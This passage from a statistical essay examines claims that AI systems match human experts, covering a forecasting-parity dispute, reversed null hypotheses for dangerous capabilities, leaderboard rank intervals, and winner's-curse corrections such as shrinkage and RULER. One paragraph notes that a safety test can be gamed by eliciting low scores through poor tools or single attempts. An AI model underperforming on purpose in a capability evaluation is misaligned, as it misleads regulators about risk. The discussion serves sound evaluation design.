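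Collecting more AI forecasts would remove only part of the uncertainty. The superforecasters' score comes from 57 market questions and so has a standard error of about 0.009. Even if the institute knew Cassi's true score exactly, the interval for the gap would extend about 0.017 to each side. A new round of human forecasts, with the AI answering the same questions, would reduce this uncertainty and allow a paired comparison.

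The overall p-values are also less favorable to the AI systems than "indistinguishable" suggests. If each one tests for a superforecaster lead, Cassi trailed by about 0.2 standard errors and the other three systems by 1.0 to 1.1. For someone who started with no opinion about which side was better, the chance that the superforecasters are more accurate is then about 59% against Cassi and about 85% against each of the others. A reasonable best guess is that Cassi was level with the superforecasters. The xAI and Google DeepMind systems were probably somewhat behind, by an amount that may or may not matter.

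The institute included most of the necessary warnings. Its title says AI has "likely" reached parity. It notes that its statistical extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the wide overlap between intervals is more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The evidence was stronger on dataset questions, where 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, but the institute considers those questions a less human-like test because AI is well suited to looking up data and calculating base rates.

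People sometimes repeated the claim without these warnings. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, and linked to the July post as evidence. This may well be true by now, because AI systems have kept improving since Cassi entered its system in May. The institute had planned a new superforecaster round for the autumn, which would be a much better basis for the claim than the 2024 forecasts.

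### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment published a rebuttal eight days after the institute's announcement. The company sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its arguments can be checked independently of that interest.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects to comparing AI systems that improve every few months with a fixed human baseline. The 2024 superforecasters also worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. This is a good reason not to extend the claim to superforecasters at their best. Taking the median of 39 forecasts provides some of the benefit of a team, but not the benefit of discussion.

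The age of the baseline could distort the comparison in either direction. The adjustment measures both groups against market prices, so it works only if beating the market was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. The AI forecasters face a harder test than the superforecasters did if markets have become more accurate, perhaps because AI systems now trade on them, but an easier one if the newer questions leave more room to improve on the price. Dominus checked whether the mix of certain and uncertain questions mattered and found that it changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

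Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. Forecasters on ForecastBench see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. But the superforecasters also saw prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". In an analysis of 527 forecasters, Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's 100-point index. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points more than that and Cassi 5.7 points more, so copying the displayed price doesn't fully explain Cassi's score. Cassi may still rely heavily on prices, including more recent ones that it finds for itself.

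The objection to the questions themselves is harder to dismiss. The institute values market questions because many require judgment about unusual events. Good Judgment points out that anyone can use sports or climate statistics to approach some of the institute's examples, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A company's clients are more likely to ask about a coup or a new regulation. Even with a narrow interval, parity on ForecastBench is weak evidence of parity on such questions.

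Two pieces of Good Judgment's evidence are weaker. It cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market, which superforecasters have beaten. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so a test that began in November 2024 covers about 14 decisions, most of them easy to predict by the day of the meeting. Good Judgment also quotes Metaculus's statement that its professionals had led "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That was correct in July, but in September *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that their lead was small in the spring, and it was smaller still in the summer.

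The Metaculus comparisons avoid much of what Good Judgment criticizes, because professionals and bots answered the same questions in the same week and the professionals could talk to one another. The comparisons are therefore better evidence of parity than the July claim, even though Metaculus reported that the humans had won.

### Who should have to prove what

When the data are inconclusive, people tend to go on believing the null hypothesis, so the choice of null hypothesis should depend on who would be harmed by a mistake.

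A developer that claims parity in its marketing should have to show it. The developer chooses the test, profits from the claim, and can usually afford more data, while customers lose out if the product falls short. Lightning Rod, which develops forecasting models, published a 2026 post titled *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range*. The text describes AI forecasters as "this close to human superforecaster performance". A "range" could mean almost anything. Customers could check a claim that the model is at most a stated number of points worse than superforecasters, with an interval to support it.

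The default should be reversed when a capability is dangerous. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an AI can match expert virologists at work that could help someone make a biological weapon. If the regulator assumes the AI is inferior until a test proves parity, a small test will make almost any model look safe. It is safer to start from the null hypothesis that the AI comes within Δ of the experts, and to require the developer to reject it by showing that the whole interval for the gap lies below −Δ.

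The Metaculus results show how much this changes. If forecasting were the dangerous capability and the margin were 5 points, the bots of late 2024, with an interval of −18.8 to 1.0, could neither support a marketing claim of parity nor pass a safety test. The bots of the previous quarter were significantly worse than the professionals, but they would also fail the safety test because their interval reached −0.7, which is within the margin. Only the two seasons of early 2025 would show that the bots fell short by more than 5 points.

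The margin should probably be wider for a dangerous capability. An AI somewhat worse than a virologist could still be dangerous, because it can answer thousands of people at any hour and most of them have no virologist to ask. For some risks, the better comparison is between novices who have the AI and novices who don't, rather than between the AI and experts.

Under this default, a noisy test could keep a harmless and useful model off the market. When experts are expensive and suitable tasks are few, even a model far below expert level might not pass. A regulator could reduce this risk by allowing a limited release while testing continues, or by accepting a less strict significance level where the possible harm is small.

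Reversing the null hypothesis does not remove every incentive to test badly. A developer can no longer benefit from a small sample, but it can still get a low score by giving the AI poor tools, little time or a single attempt. A safety test therefore needs evidence that someone, preferably an outside group with no stake in a low score, tried hard to get the model's best performance.

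## Intervals for ranks on a leaderboard that includes experts

An expert panel's rank on a leaderboard depends on its gap to every model in the table. Many later studies calculated intervals for ranks using the method from Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's *League tables and their limitations* (1996), which dealt with schools and hospitals. *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation* (Goldstein, 2013) reports results for 266 English secondary schools with a median year group of 190 pupils. After adjustment for the pupils' earlier test scores and backgrounds, about half the schools had a 95% interval that included the average.

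Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, calculated intervals for clinics' ranks. They compared live birth rates from 25,730 treatments at 52 British fertility clinics, adjusted for the patients' ages and other factors. They drew a plausible true rate for each clinic from a normal curve centered on its observed rate, ranked the 52 drawn rates, and repeated this 10,000 times. Each clinic's rank interval was the middle 95% of its simulated ranks.

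Bourne Hall Clinic ranked 25th from the bottom, with a birth rate of 14.1%. It had carried out 1,315 treatments, more than the number of questions in most AI tests, but the interval for its rank still ran from 15th to 36th. Newham General Hospital had carried out only 68 treatments, and its interval ran from third from the bottom to third from the top. Only one clinic could be placed in the bottom quarter with confidence.

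The clinics' adjusted rates ranged from 4.9% to 23.7%, and 18 clinics differed significantly from the national average. But most clinics had rates close to those of many others, so a small change in a clinic's rate could change its rank by many places. Sheffield Fertility Centre fell 22 places in a year because its rate dropped by 4.2 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant.

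### Testing every pair and counting the results

Statisticians now have a more reliable method than simulating ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, apply it to AI models, using a procedure that the statistician Sture Holm described in 2013. With rank 1 as the best, the steps for one entry at the 95% level are:

1. Divide the difference between this entry and each other entry by the standard error of that difference.
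2. Calculate two one-sided p-values for each comparison, one for the claim that the other entry is better and one for the claim that it is worse.
3. Apply Holm's correction separately to the "better" and "worse" p-values, at a level of 0.025 each. With *K* comparisons, compare the smallest p-value with 0.025/*K*, the next with 0.025/(*K* − 1), and so on. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold.
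4. The best possible rank is 1 plus the number of entries that passed as better. The worst possible rank is the total number of entries minus the number that passed as worse.

In each direction, Holm's correction keeps the chance of one or more false findings at or below 2.5%. This holds however the comparisons are correlated, which matters here because every comparison uses the same panel score, so an unlucky panel will look worse against all the models at once.

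Suppose a leaderboard has six entries: model A with 78%, B with 76%, C with 75%, an expert panel with 74%, D with 70% and E with 64%. Every paired difference has a standard error of 2 points. The table shows each Holm step for the panel and for model A.

| Entry | Claim tested | Difference / standard error | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | A is better | 2.0 | 0.023 | 0.025/5 = 0.005 | Fails, stop |
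| Panel | E is worse | 5.0 | 0.0000003 | 0.025/5 = 0.005 | Passes |
| Panel | D is worse | 2.0 | 0.023 | 0.025/4 = 0.00625 | Fails, stop |
| Model A | B is better | −1.0 | 0.84 | 0.025/5 = 0.005 | Fails, stop |
| Model A | E is worse | 7.0 | Below 0.0000001 | 0.025/5 = 0.005 | Passes |
| Model A | D is worse | 4.0 | 0.00003 | 0.025/4 = 0.00625 | Passes |
| Model A | Panel is worse | 2.0 | 0.023 | 0.025/3 = 0.0083 | Fails, stop |

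The leaderboard lists the panel fourth, but its rank interval is 1 to 5 because no model is distinguishably better than the panel and one is distinguishably worse. Model A's interval is 1 to 4.

With four times as many tasks, the standard errors would fall to 1 point. Model A's interval would then narrowly exclude every rank but first, while the panel could still be anywhere from second to fourth. Entries in the middle of a table are usually harder to place than those at the ends because they have close competitors on both sides.

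The standard error of 2 points allows for new tasks but not for new experts. If the panel's score is the average of five experts whose skill varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, generalizing to other experts of the same kind raises the standard error of the panel's differences from the models to √(2² + 10²/5), or 4.9 points. Even the 10-point difference from model E then no longer passes the test, and the panel's interval becomes 1 to 6, the whole table. Models don't need this adjustment because the model on the leaderboard is the one people will use, so an expert entry usually needs a wider interval than the models around it.

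### One entry or the whole table

The intervals so far are marginal. Each one contains its own entry's true rank at least 95% of the time, but on a leaderboard with 40 entries, as many as two intervals could miss the true rank on average. Simultaneous intervals are wider, and at least 95% of the time they contain every entry's true rank at once.

Applying a single Holm correction at 0.05 to all 30 one-sided tests (two for each of the 15 pairs) makes the example's intervals simultaneous. The first threshold is then 0.05/30, or about 0.0017.

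| Entry | Score | Marginal interval | Simultaneous interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Model B | 76% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Model C | 75% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| Expert panel | 74% | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Model D | 70% | 4 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Model E | 64% | 6 | 6 |

Only the rank intervals for C and D change. The five-point difference between them has a p-value of 0.0062, which is significant when considering either model alone but not after correcting for all 30 tests.

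Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe software for both kinds of interval, based on earlier work by Mogstad and others. The software replaces Holm's thresholds with one found by simulation, which can be less strict because it accounts for how the comparisons are correlated. Their example uses 37 countries' mathematics scores in the 2018 PISA tests of 15-year-olds. The United Kingdom came 13th, with a marginal interval of 7 to 23. The software can also list every entry that might belong in the top few, and in this example twelve countries could have been in the true top five.

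The marginal interval is right for someone who cared about the United Kingdom before seeing the results, but someone who picks a surprising country out of the table needs a simultaneous interval. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018) point out in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* that some earlier researchers had corrected only for each institution's own comparisons with the others, which isn't enough for statements about the whole table.

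Al Mohamad and colleagues use a test by the statistician John Tukey that sets one threshold for all pairs. In the six-entry example, any two entries would have to differ by about 5.7 points to be told apart, and the intervals are the same as the simultaneous ones above. When they applied the test to deaths after aneurysm surgery at 61 Dutch hospitals, nearly every hospital could have had any rank from 1 to 61. The test did find differences in the type of surgery that hospitals performed, and only seven hospitals could have ranked first on that measure.

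A marginal interval is often enough for parity claims, because the expert panel is an obvious entry to choose in advance. This interval already accounts for comparing the panel with every model. A laboratory that wants to say which models could be first needs simultaneous intervals. Both kinds are designed to be calculated once, so anyone who checks a live leaderboard every week needs intervals that stay valid under continuous monitoring.

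### Why simulated ranks fail when entries are nearly tied

Marshall and Spiegelhalter's simulation is easy to run, as is a similar bootstrap that redraws the test questions and re-ranks the models each time. But both can give intervals that are much too narrow when entries are nearly tied.

Suppose ten entries are equally good. Their observed scores will still differ by luck, and the highest will be about 1.5 standard errors above its true score on average. The bootstrap redraws scores around the observed ones, so this luck carries over into every redraw as if it were skill. The top entry would typically come last in only about one redraw in a thousand, so the interval for its rank would exclude last place, even though a fresh test could rank it anywhere.

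For this reason, statisticians often define the true rank of tied entries as a set. If ten entries tie for first, each has the ranks 1 to 10, and a valid interval has to contain all of them. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, bootstrap intervals set to levels between 90% and 98% contained all the true ranks for only 66% of entries on average, compared with 98% for intervals from pairwise tests. Without ties, the bootstrap intervals also reached 98%.

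Coverage can also be too low when true scores are close but not equal. This matters because the set definition is demanding and two models may rarely have exactly the same true score. Al Mohamad and colleagues tested an extension of the simulation method that was supposed to cover all the true ranks in a table 90% of the time. They simulated institutions whose true scores differed by small amounts compared with the standard errors. The method covered all the true ranks in 47% of tables with ten institutions and in practically none with 50.

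This flaw is serious for parity claims, because an AI that has matched the experts is tied or nearly tied with them, which is when the bootstrap is least reliable. The fertility clinics' intervals are wide but may still be too narrow, because many clinics in the middle of that table had similar rates.

One can still bootstrap the differences between entries' scores instead of their ranks. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) contrasts the two approaches. A rank can jump when two scores cross, but a difference changes smoothly, so bootstrapped intervals for the differences remain valid when entries are close, provided that they cover all the relevant differences at once. Counting how many of these intervals exclude zero then gives an interval for the rank. Rank intervals from pairwise methods tend to be wider than necessary. In Neuhof and Benjamini's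 simulations without ties, they contained the true rank 99.9% of the time.

### Ranks on a new task

A rank interval can describe a model's rank on tasks in the test or the rank it would have on a new task. Neuhof and Benjamini give a separate method for each. They apply them to MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, and treat each subject as a task. The first method gives each model an interval for its rank on each subject. The models fell into several distinct groups in high school macroeconomics, but none could be told apart in abstract algebra.

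The second method predicts a model's rank on a new subject. It takes the model's rank intervals on the observed subjects, sorts their best ranks and their worst ranks separately, and trims the extremes. With 47 subjects, Neuhof and Benjamini's prediction interval ran from the 12th-smallest best rank to the 36th-smallest worst rank. Such an interval is guaranteed only to contain the model's rank on a new subject at least 45% of the time, because trimming can make it miss 50% of the time and errors in the subject intervals another 5%.

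A stronger guarantee requires less trimming, and the number of tasks limits how strong the guarantee can be. With *N* tasks, the loss from trimming is at least 2/(*N* + 1) unless the interval covers the whole table. The guarantee for a test of ten medical specialties could therefore be at most 82%, however many questions each specialty had. A 95% guarantee would require at least 39 specialties.

More questions per task narrow the rank intervals for the observed tasks, but they may not narrow the prediction interval for a new task much. If physicians' true rank is first in some specialties and tenth in others, their rank in a new specialty remains uncertain even when every existing rank is known exactly. A prediction interval can also be wide because the data are noisy. In a comparison of 44 machine-learning models on 51 datasets, Neuhof and Benjamini found two models with identical prediction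 intervals. One had wide rank intervals on most datasets, while the other had a precise rank on some and a very uncertain one on others. More data might help with the first model, but for the second, finding out which datasets suit it would be more useful.

Goldstein describes the same problem with schools. Parents choose a secondary school from the latest exam results, but their child will take those exams five or six years later. When Goldstein and George Leckie predicted the future ranks of 19 secondary schools in Bristol, all the intervals overlapped. When they compared just three of the schools, as a family might, the most promising had a 44% chance of being the best. Goldstein therefore sees league tables mainly as a way to find schools that may have problems and need a closer look.

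An AI model's rank can also change with the kind of request. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) analyzed about 140,000 votes from Arena, the leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. It estimated how ten models would rank on prompts with a single category tag, such as code or creative writing.

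| Model | Code | Problem solving | Specificity | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 5 (3 to 8) | 9 (6 to 10) | 1 (1 to 1) | 2 (1 to 7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1 to 4) | 2 (1 to 8) | 10 (6 to 10) | 1 (1 to 7) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1 to 4) | 3 (1 to 8) | 3 (2 to 9) | 3 (1 to 7) |
| Amazon Nova | 10 (9 to 10) | 8 (1 to 10) | 8 (2 to 10) | 9 (7 to 10) |

Grok-4's intervals for specificity and problem solving don't overlap, which is fairly good evidence that its rank depends on the prompt. Most of the other changes in rank could be noise. ChatGPT-4o's estimated rank is second or third in all four categories, but its interval for specificity runs from 2 to 9.

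Even the result for Grok-4 needs some caution. Its interval is the most striking of the 100 marginal intervals in the full results, and on average up to five of those could be wrong. Many prompts also have several tags. The model behind the table assumes that the effects of the tags add up, so its estimate for a prompt tagged only with specificity may rest largely on prompts that also had other tags. In a separate analysis of five older models, Avelar Menendez and colleagues found that rank intervals widened as prompts got longer, until the data no longer supported an order among several of the models.

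Arena has no human entries, so we cannot use these votes to estimate how an expert panel's rank would change with the kind of prompt. Professional writers would presumably do better against the models on creative writing than on code. A single rank across all kinds of prompt would hide this variation for human experts, as it does for Grok-4.

### What rank intervals add to an interval on the gap

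In the six-entry example, model A's 4-point lead over the panel is statistically significant (95% interval 0.1 to 7.9). Yet the panel's rank interval starts at 1, which means the tests did not show any model to be better than the panel.

The interval on the gap is the right one if somebody named model A before the test. If people are interested in model A only because it came first, the rank interval is the right one, because it allows for the chance that any of the five models got lucky against the panel. The best rank in the panel's interval therefore shows whether any model on the leaderboard has beaten the experts. If that rank were 3, at least two models would have done so, with at most a 2.5% chance that the procedure had wrongly counted any model as better.

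The same reasoning applies to the PubMedQA comparison, where the best of fourteen models led the expert by 18 questions. If that model had been named in advance, its lead would be significant if there were at most 84 questions that only one of them got right. To exclude first place from the expert's rank interval, the lead must meet the first Holm threshold of 0.025/14, which lowers the limit to 38 questions. The lead is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that any of the fourteen models has passed the expert.

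However, a rank interval alone cannot show that a model matches experts. A laboratory could test a model on only a few questions, get an interval of 1 to 20, and advertise the model as "statistically tied for first". To show a match, the laboratory would still need an equivalence or noninferiority test on the gap between the model's performance and the experts'.

A more basic objection is that ranks discard the size of differences. Neuhof and Benjamini calculated rank intervals for 45 models on Arena from 2025 data. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval included only first place, and its 44-point lead over second-placed o3 means it should win about 56 of every 100 votes between them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, six places below o3, trailed it by only 19 points, so o3 should win about 53 of every 100 votes between those two.

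Ranks also depend on which other models are entered. If the developer of model A submitted five slightly different versions, the panel in the example could drop from fourth to eighth with no change in its ability or the models'. Extra entries make the tests stricter too. With 50 models instead of five, the largest lead over the panel would have to be about 6.6 points, rather than 5.2, to pass the first Holm step.

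An indifference margin deals with the objection about size. It is the largest difference that one is willing to ignore, written δ. Instead of testing whether one entry is better than another, one tests whether it is better by more than δ, using

(difference − δ) / standard error.

Suppose the six-entry leaderboard had enough data to give every difference a standard error of 0.25 points. Without a margin, the panel's interval would contain only fourth place, even though the panel is just one point behind model C. With a margin of 2 points, only model A counts as better than the panel, and D and E count as worse. The panel's interval is then 2 to 4, which better reflects that it is almost level with models B and C. Neuhof and Benjamini used a 2-point margin in the same way on MMLU.

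As with an equivalence margin, researchers should choose δ before they see the scores, or use one part of the data to choose it and the rest to calculate the ranks. For a parity claim, it makes sense to use the same margin for the ranks as for the gap. Even with a margin, developers can still enter many versions of a strong model, so a leaderboard should also count only one entry per developer when it reports how many have passed the experts. The ranks still don't show how far ahead an entry is, so Neuhof and Benjamini recommend publishing the scores next to the rank intervals.

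## Correcting the score of a model picked because it came first

Suppose ten models all have a true score of 70%, and each attempts 200 tasks. The standard error of each score is 3.2 points, so some models will score well above 70% by luck, and one of those will come first. The top score therefore tends to overstate the true performance of the model that earned it, an effect called the winner's curse.

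The top score is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations too high, as with a baseline that uses the best of ten experts. Here that is 1.54 × 3.24 = 5 percentage points, so the best of the ten models should score about 75%. If the experts' true score is 72%, all ten models are worse than the experts, yet there is a 96% chance that at least one scores above 72%. The chance is 27% for a single model named in advance.

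Models that attempt the same tasks share some of their luck, and the shared part doesn't help any one of them to win. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*, the top score is too high by an average of

*e<sub>m</sub>* × SE × √(1 − *r*),

where *e<sub>m</sub>* is the average highest value among *m* draws from a standard normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of the ten should score about 3.5 points too high, which still puts it above the experts.

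| Models compared | Average excess of the top score, independent errors (points) | Average excess, errors correlated at 0.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 5.7 |

The same formula gives a rough check on the PubMedQA comparison, where the best of fourteen models scored 81.6% and the expert scored 78.0%. If all fourteen models had a true score of 78.1%, their average, and their errors correlated at 0.5, the top score would average about 80.3%. Much of the 3.6-point lead over the expert could therefore be luck.

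These figures are for equally good models, where the winner's curse is strongest. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of models on 500 tasks. When the true scores were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score was 1.2 points too high on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the true scores were 50% and 60%, the bias was less than a hundredth of a point, because the better model nearly always won, whether or not it was lucky.

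Scores at the bottom of a table have the opposite bias, as Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inference for Losers*, because a model that comes last has probably had bad luck.

### Shrinking scores toward the average

Shrinkage pulls a noisy score toward the average of comparable entries, by more when the score is noisier. The formula is

shrunken score = group average + *B* × (observed score − group average),

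*B* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + SE²),

where *τ*² is the variance of the models' true scores.

With 200 tasks, the sampling variance SE² is about 10.5. Suppose the models' true scores average 70% with a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2 points. Then *B* is 4/14.5 = 0.28, and an observed score of 76% shrinks to 70 + 0.28 × 6 = 71.7%. Real differences between models account for only 28% of the variance in observed scores, so on average 28% of a model's lead over the group is real.

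If the true scores follow a normal curve, the remaining uncertainty around 71.7% has a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The chance that the model's true score is above the experts' 72% is about 42%. Ignoring the other nine models would have put that chance at 89%.

The shrunken score needs no further correction for the model having come first. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) explains that the scores already determine which model came first, so learning which one did adds no information. This holds only if the assumed distribution of true scores is right.

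Shrinkage can also reorder models that attempted different numbers of tasks. In the same group, a score of 78% on 50 tasks shrinks to 70.7%, while a score of 75% on 500 tasks shrinks only to 72.4%. When every model attempts the same tasks, the standard errors are nearly equal and the order stays the same.

### Estimating how much models really differ

The analyst can't observe *τ*² directly, so empirical Bayes methods estimate it from the table itself. The variance of the observed scores is *τ*² plus the sampling variance, so the analyst subtracts the sampling variance from the observed variance. If ten scores have a variance of 14.5 and the sampling variance is 10.5, the estimate of *τ*² is 4.

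With ten models, the estimate of *τ*² is very unreliable. If the true *τ*² is 4, the variance of the ten observed scores will fall between about 4 and 31 in 95% of cases. About three times in ten it will be below 10.5, which makes the estimate of *τ*² zero or negative and shrinks every score all the way to the group average. At the top of the range, the estimate is about 20, and the score of 76% shrinks only to 73.9%. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey likewise expect the estimation to be hard in one of their examples, which has 13 training sites.

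The correction can also go wrong by ignoring that the models were tested on the same tasks. If their errors correlate at 0.5, only half of the sampling variance appears as differences between models, so the analyst should subtract 5.25 instead of 10.5. Subtracting the full 10.5 makes the models look more alike than they are and shrinks their scores too much.

The correction also depends on which entries count as comparable. Suppose the table also contains dozens of old, weak models, which lower the average to 55% and raise *τ*² to 200. The 76% then shrinks only to 75%. The leading models may be as closely matched as before, and the winner's score may owe as much to luck, but the formula corrects it less because scores across the whole group vary more.

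Even with plenty of data, the assumed shape of the distribution can be wrong. Andrews and colleagues tested empirical Bayes intervals on neighborhood-level estimates of how far children from poor families rise in the income distribution in the 50 largest US commuting zones. They made the usual assumption that the true values follow a normal curve. In simulations based on the real data, the share of intervals for the selected neighborhoods that contained the true value ranged from 1% in some zones to over 80% in others. The share was lower on average in zones where the normal curve fitted worse.

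### What to do with the experts' score

Experts don't belong to the population of models, so the models' average is little evidence of how good the experts are. Suppose experts score 80% on the 200 tasks while the models average 70%. If an analyst includes the experts in the pool, their score shrinks to 72.8%. The best model's score shrinks from 76% to 71.7%, so a 4-point expert lead becomes a lead of 1.1 points. If the experts were below the models, pooling would raise their score and shrink the AI's lead. Either way, pooling makes the two sides look closer, which favors a claim of parity.

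There are several alternatives:

- **Leave the experts' score alone.** If the researchers chose the panel before seeing any scores, its average has no winner's curse to correct.
- **Shrink experts toward other experts.** This is useful when the claim concerns a particular expert, or the best of several. The best of five accountants should shrink toward the average accountant.
- **Shrink the panel toward earlier panels.** A new group of radiologists could shrink toward the results of previous groups on similar scans. There are rarely enough comparable panels to estimate how much they vary.
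- **Shrink the gaps.** The analyst subtracts the experts' score from each model's score and shrinks these gaps toward their average. Shrinking them toward zero would assume the parity that the study is supposed to test.

For a parity claim, it is usually best to shrink the models' scores and leave the experts' score as observed. In the original example, this means comparing the best model's shrunken 71.7% with the experts' 72%. If the experts' score has a standard error of 3.2 points and the experts and the model attempted separate tasks, the interval for the gap (model minus experts) runs from about −7.5 to 6.8 points. Shrinking the gaps instead gives the same best estimate. But if the experts score low by chance, every model's gap rises at once, so averaging over more models doesn't remove that error, and the interval still has to include it.

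A method used for schools provides a way to choose a better target for shrinking the AI models' scores. The statistical models that Goldstein describes predict a school's results from its pupils' earlier test scores, then shrink the difference between the actual and predicted results. An AI model's score could similarly be shrunk toward a prediction based on its release date and its results on other benchmarks. If the prediction was 75% for the model that scored 76%, and true scores varied around such predictions with a variance of 4, the model's score would shrink to 75.3% instead of 71.7%.

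### The RULER method

Xu and colleagues developed a correction that does not assume any distribution of true scores. They call the resulting report RULER, for Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report. It starts from a table with a row for each task and a column for each model.

1. Draw *m* whole rows at random, with replacement, where *m* is *N*<sup>0.9</sup> rounded down and *N* is the number of tasks. For 500 tasks, *m* is 268.
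2. Rank the models by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the model in first place, and subtract its score on the full test from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by √(*m*/*N*), because scores on fewer tasks are noisier.
5. Subtract the result from the top score on the real leaderboard.

The same steps can correct the scores of the models ranked second, third and so on. Drawing whole rows preserves the correlation between models, since every model is scored on the same drawn tasks.

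An ordinary bootstrap would draw all 500 rows and treat small observed gaps as real. It would therefore underestimate the role of luck here, just as it makes rank intervals too narrow. Drawing fewer rows increases the noise relative to those gaps, so closely matched models change places more often, but drawing too few makes models that really differ change places too. Xu and colleagues know of no universal rule for choosing *m*. Their choice gave the smallest correction among exponents from 0.4 to 0.9 on all 14 benchmarks they studied.

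The main example is the February 2026 leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks. It had 173 entries, each a model combined with the software that runs it. Two entries, both using Claude 4.5 Opus, tied for first place with 79.2%. RULER lowers their score by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The 0.9 points is the average of the corrections for first and second place. The correction for first place alone is 1.1 points.

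The order is also uncertain across the redraws. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. Each leader's 80% rank interval runs from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues group entries into tiers whose rank intervals all share at least one rank, which puts 13 entries in the top tier. With 95% intervals, there would be 24. These intervals describe how ranks vary over the redraws. Unlike intervals from pairwise tests, they aren't guaranteed to cover all the true ranks at once.

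The tasks come from only 12 software projects, so the researchers also tried a version of the analysis that kept each project's tasks together. The correction for first place hardly changed, at 1.2 points, but the top tier fell from 13 entries to four. The size of the correction is therefore better established than the size of the tier.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Those seven may still reflect real improvement, because each previous record was probably too high as well, and some of the bias cancels when one record is subtracted from another. But an increase of 0.8 points is only four tasks. If the old and new leaders had different results on 50 of the 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 1.4 points.

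Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven. More than one model was in the top tier on 12 of the 14 benchmarks. The table shows six of the 14.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected score | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (user requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (instructions) | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
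| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| LiveBench (instruction following) | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

The largest corrections are on the two tests with 50 tasks. If experts scored 85% on LiveBench, the top-scoring model would be ahead of them before the correction and behind them after it.

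### How well the correction works

To check RULER, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, picked the model that scored highest on one half, and scored it again on the other. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark. The winner's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.4 points across the benchmarks, and RULER reduced the error to 0.7. It worked less well on some small tests. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high and RULER removed only 4.6. On Tau2 Airline, the score was 4.4 points too high and RULER removed 5.9.

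They also created 100 artificial leaderboards that resembled SWE-bench Verified but had known true scores, to compare four corrections. The typical error in the last column is the root mean squared error, which counts both random error and bias.

| Correction | Remaining bias in the winner's score (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
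| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| RULER | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Sample splitting here measures how far the winner's score falls from one half of the tasks to the other, averages that drop over many splits, and scales the result to the full test. It removed nearly all the bias, but the size of its correction varied more between leaderboards than RULER's did, so its typical error was slightly larger. Even RULER's typical error was larger than its average correction of 1.2 points, so a corrected score still needs an interval.

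Empirical Bayes removed only 22% of the bias, probably in part because it shrank every model toward a single population of 173 entries that ranged from weak to strong, so the leaders' scores barely changed. It also ignored the correlation between models. A version that compared the leaders with similar models might have done better, so the result is not strong evidence against shrinkage in general.

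RULER corrects only for luck in which tasks were on the test. If a developer tried 20 private versions and submitted the best, RULER cannot correct for that selection, because the other 19 aren't in the table.

### Shrinkage and real breakthroughs

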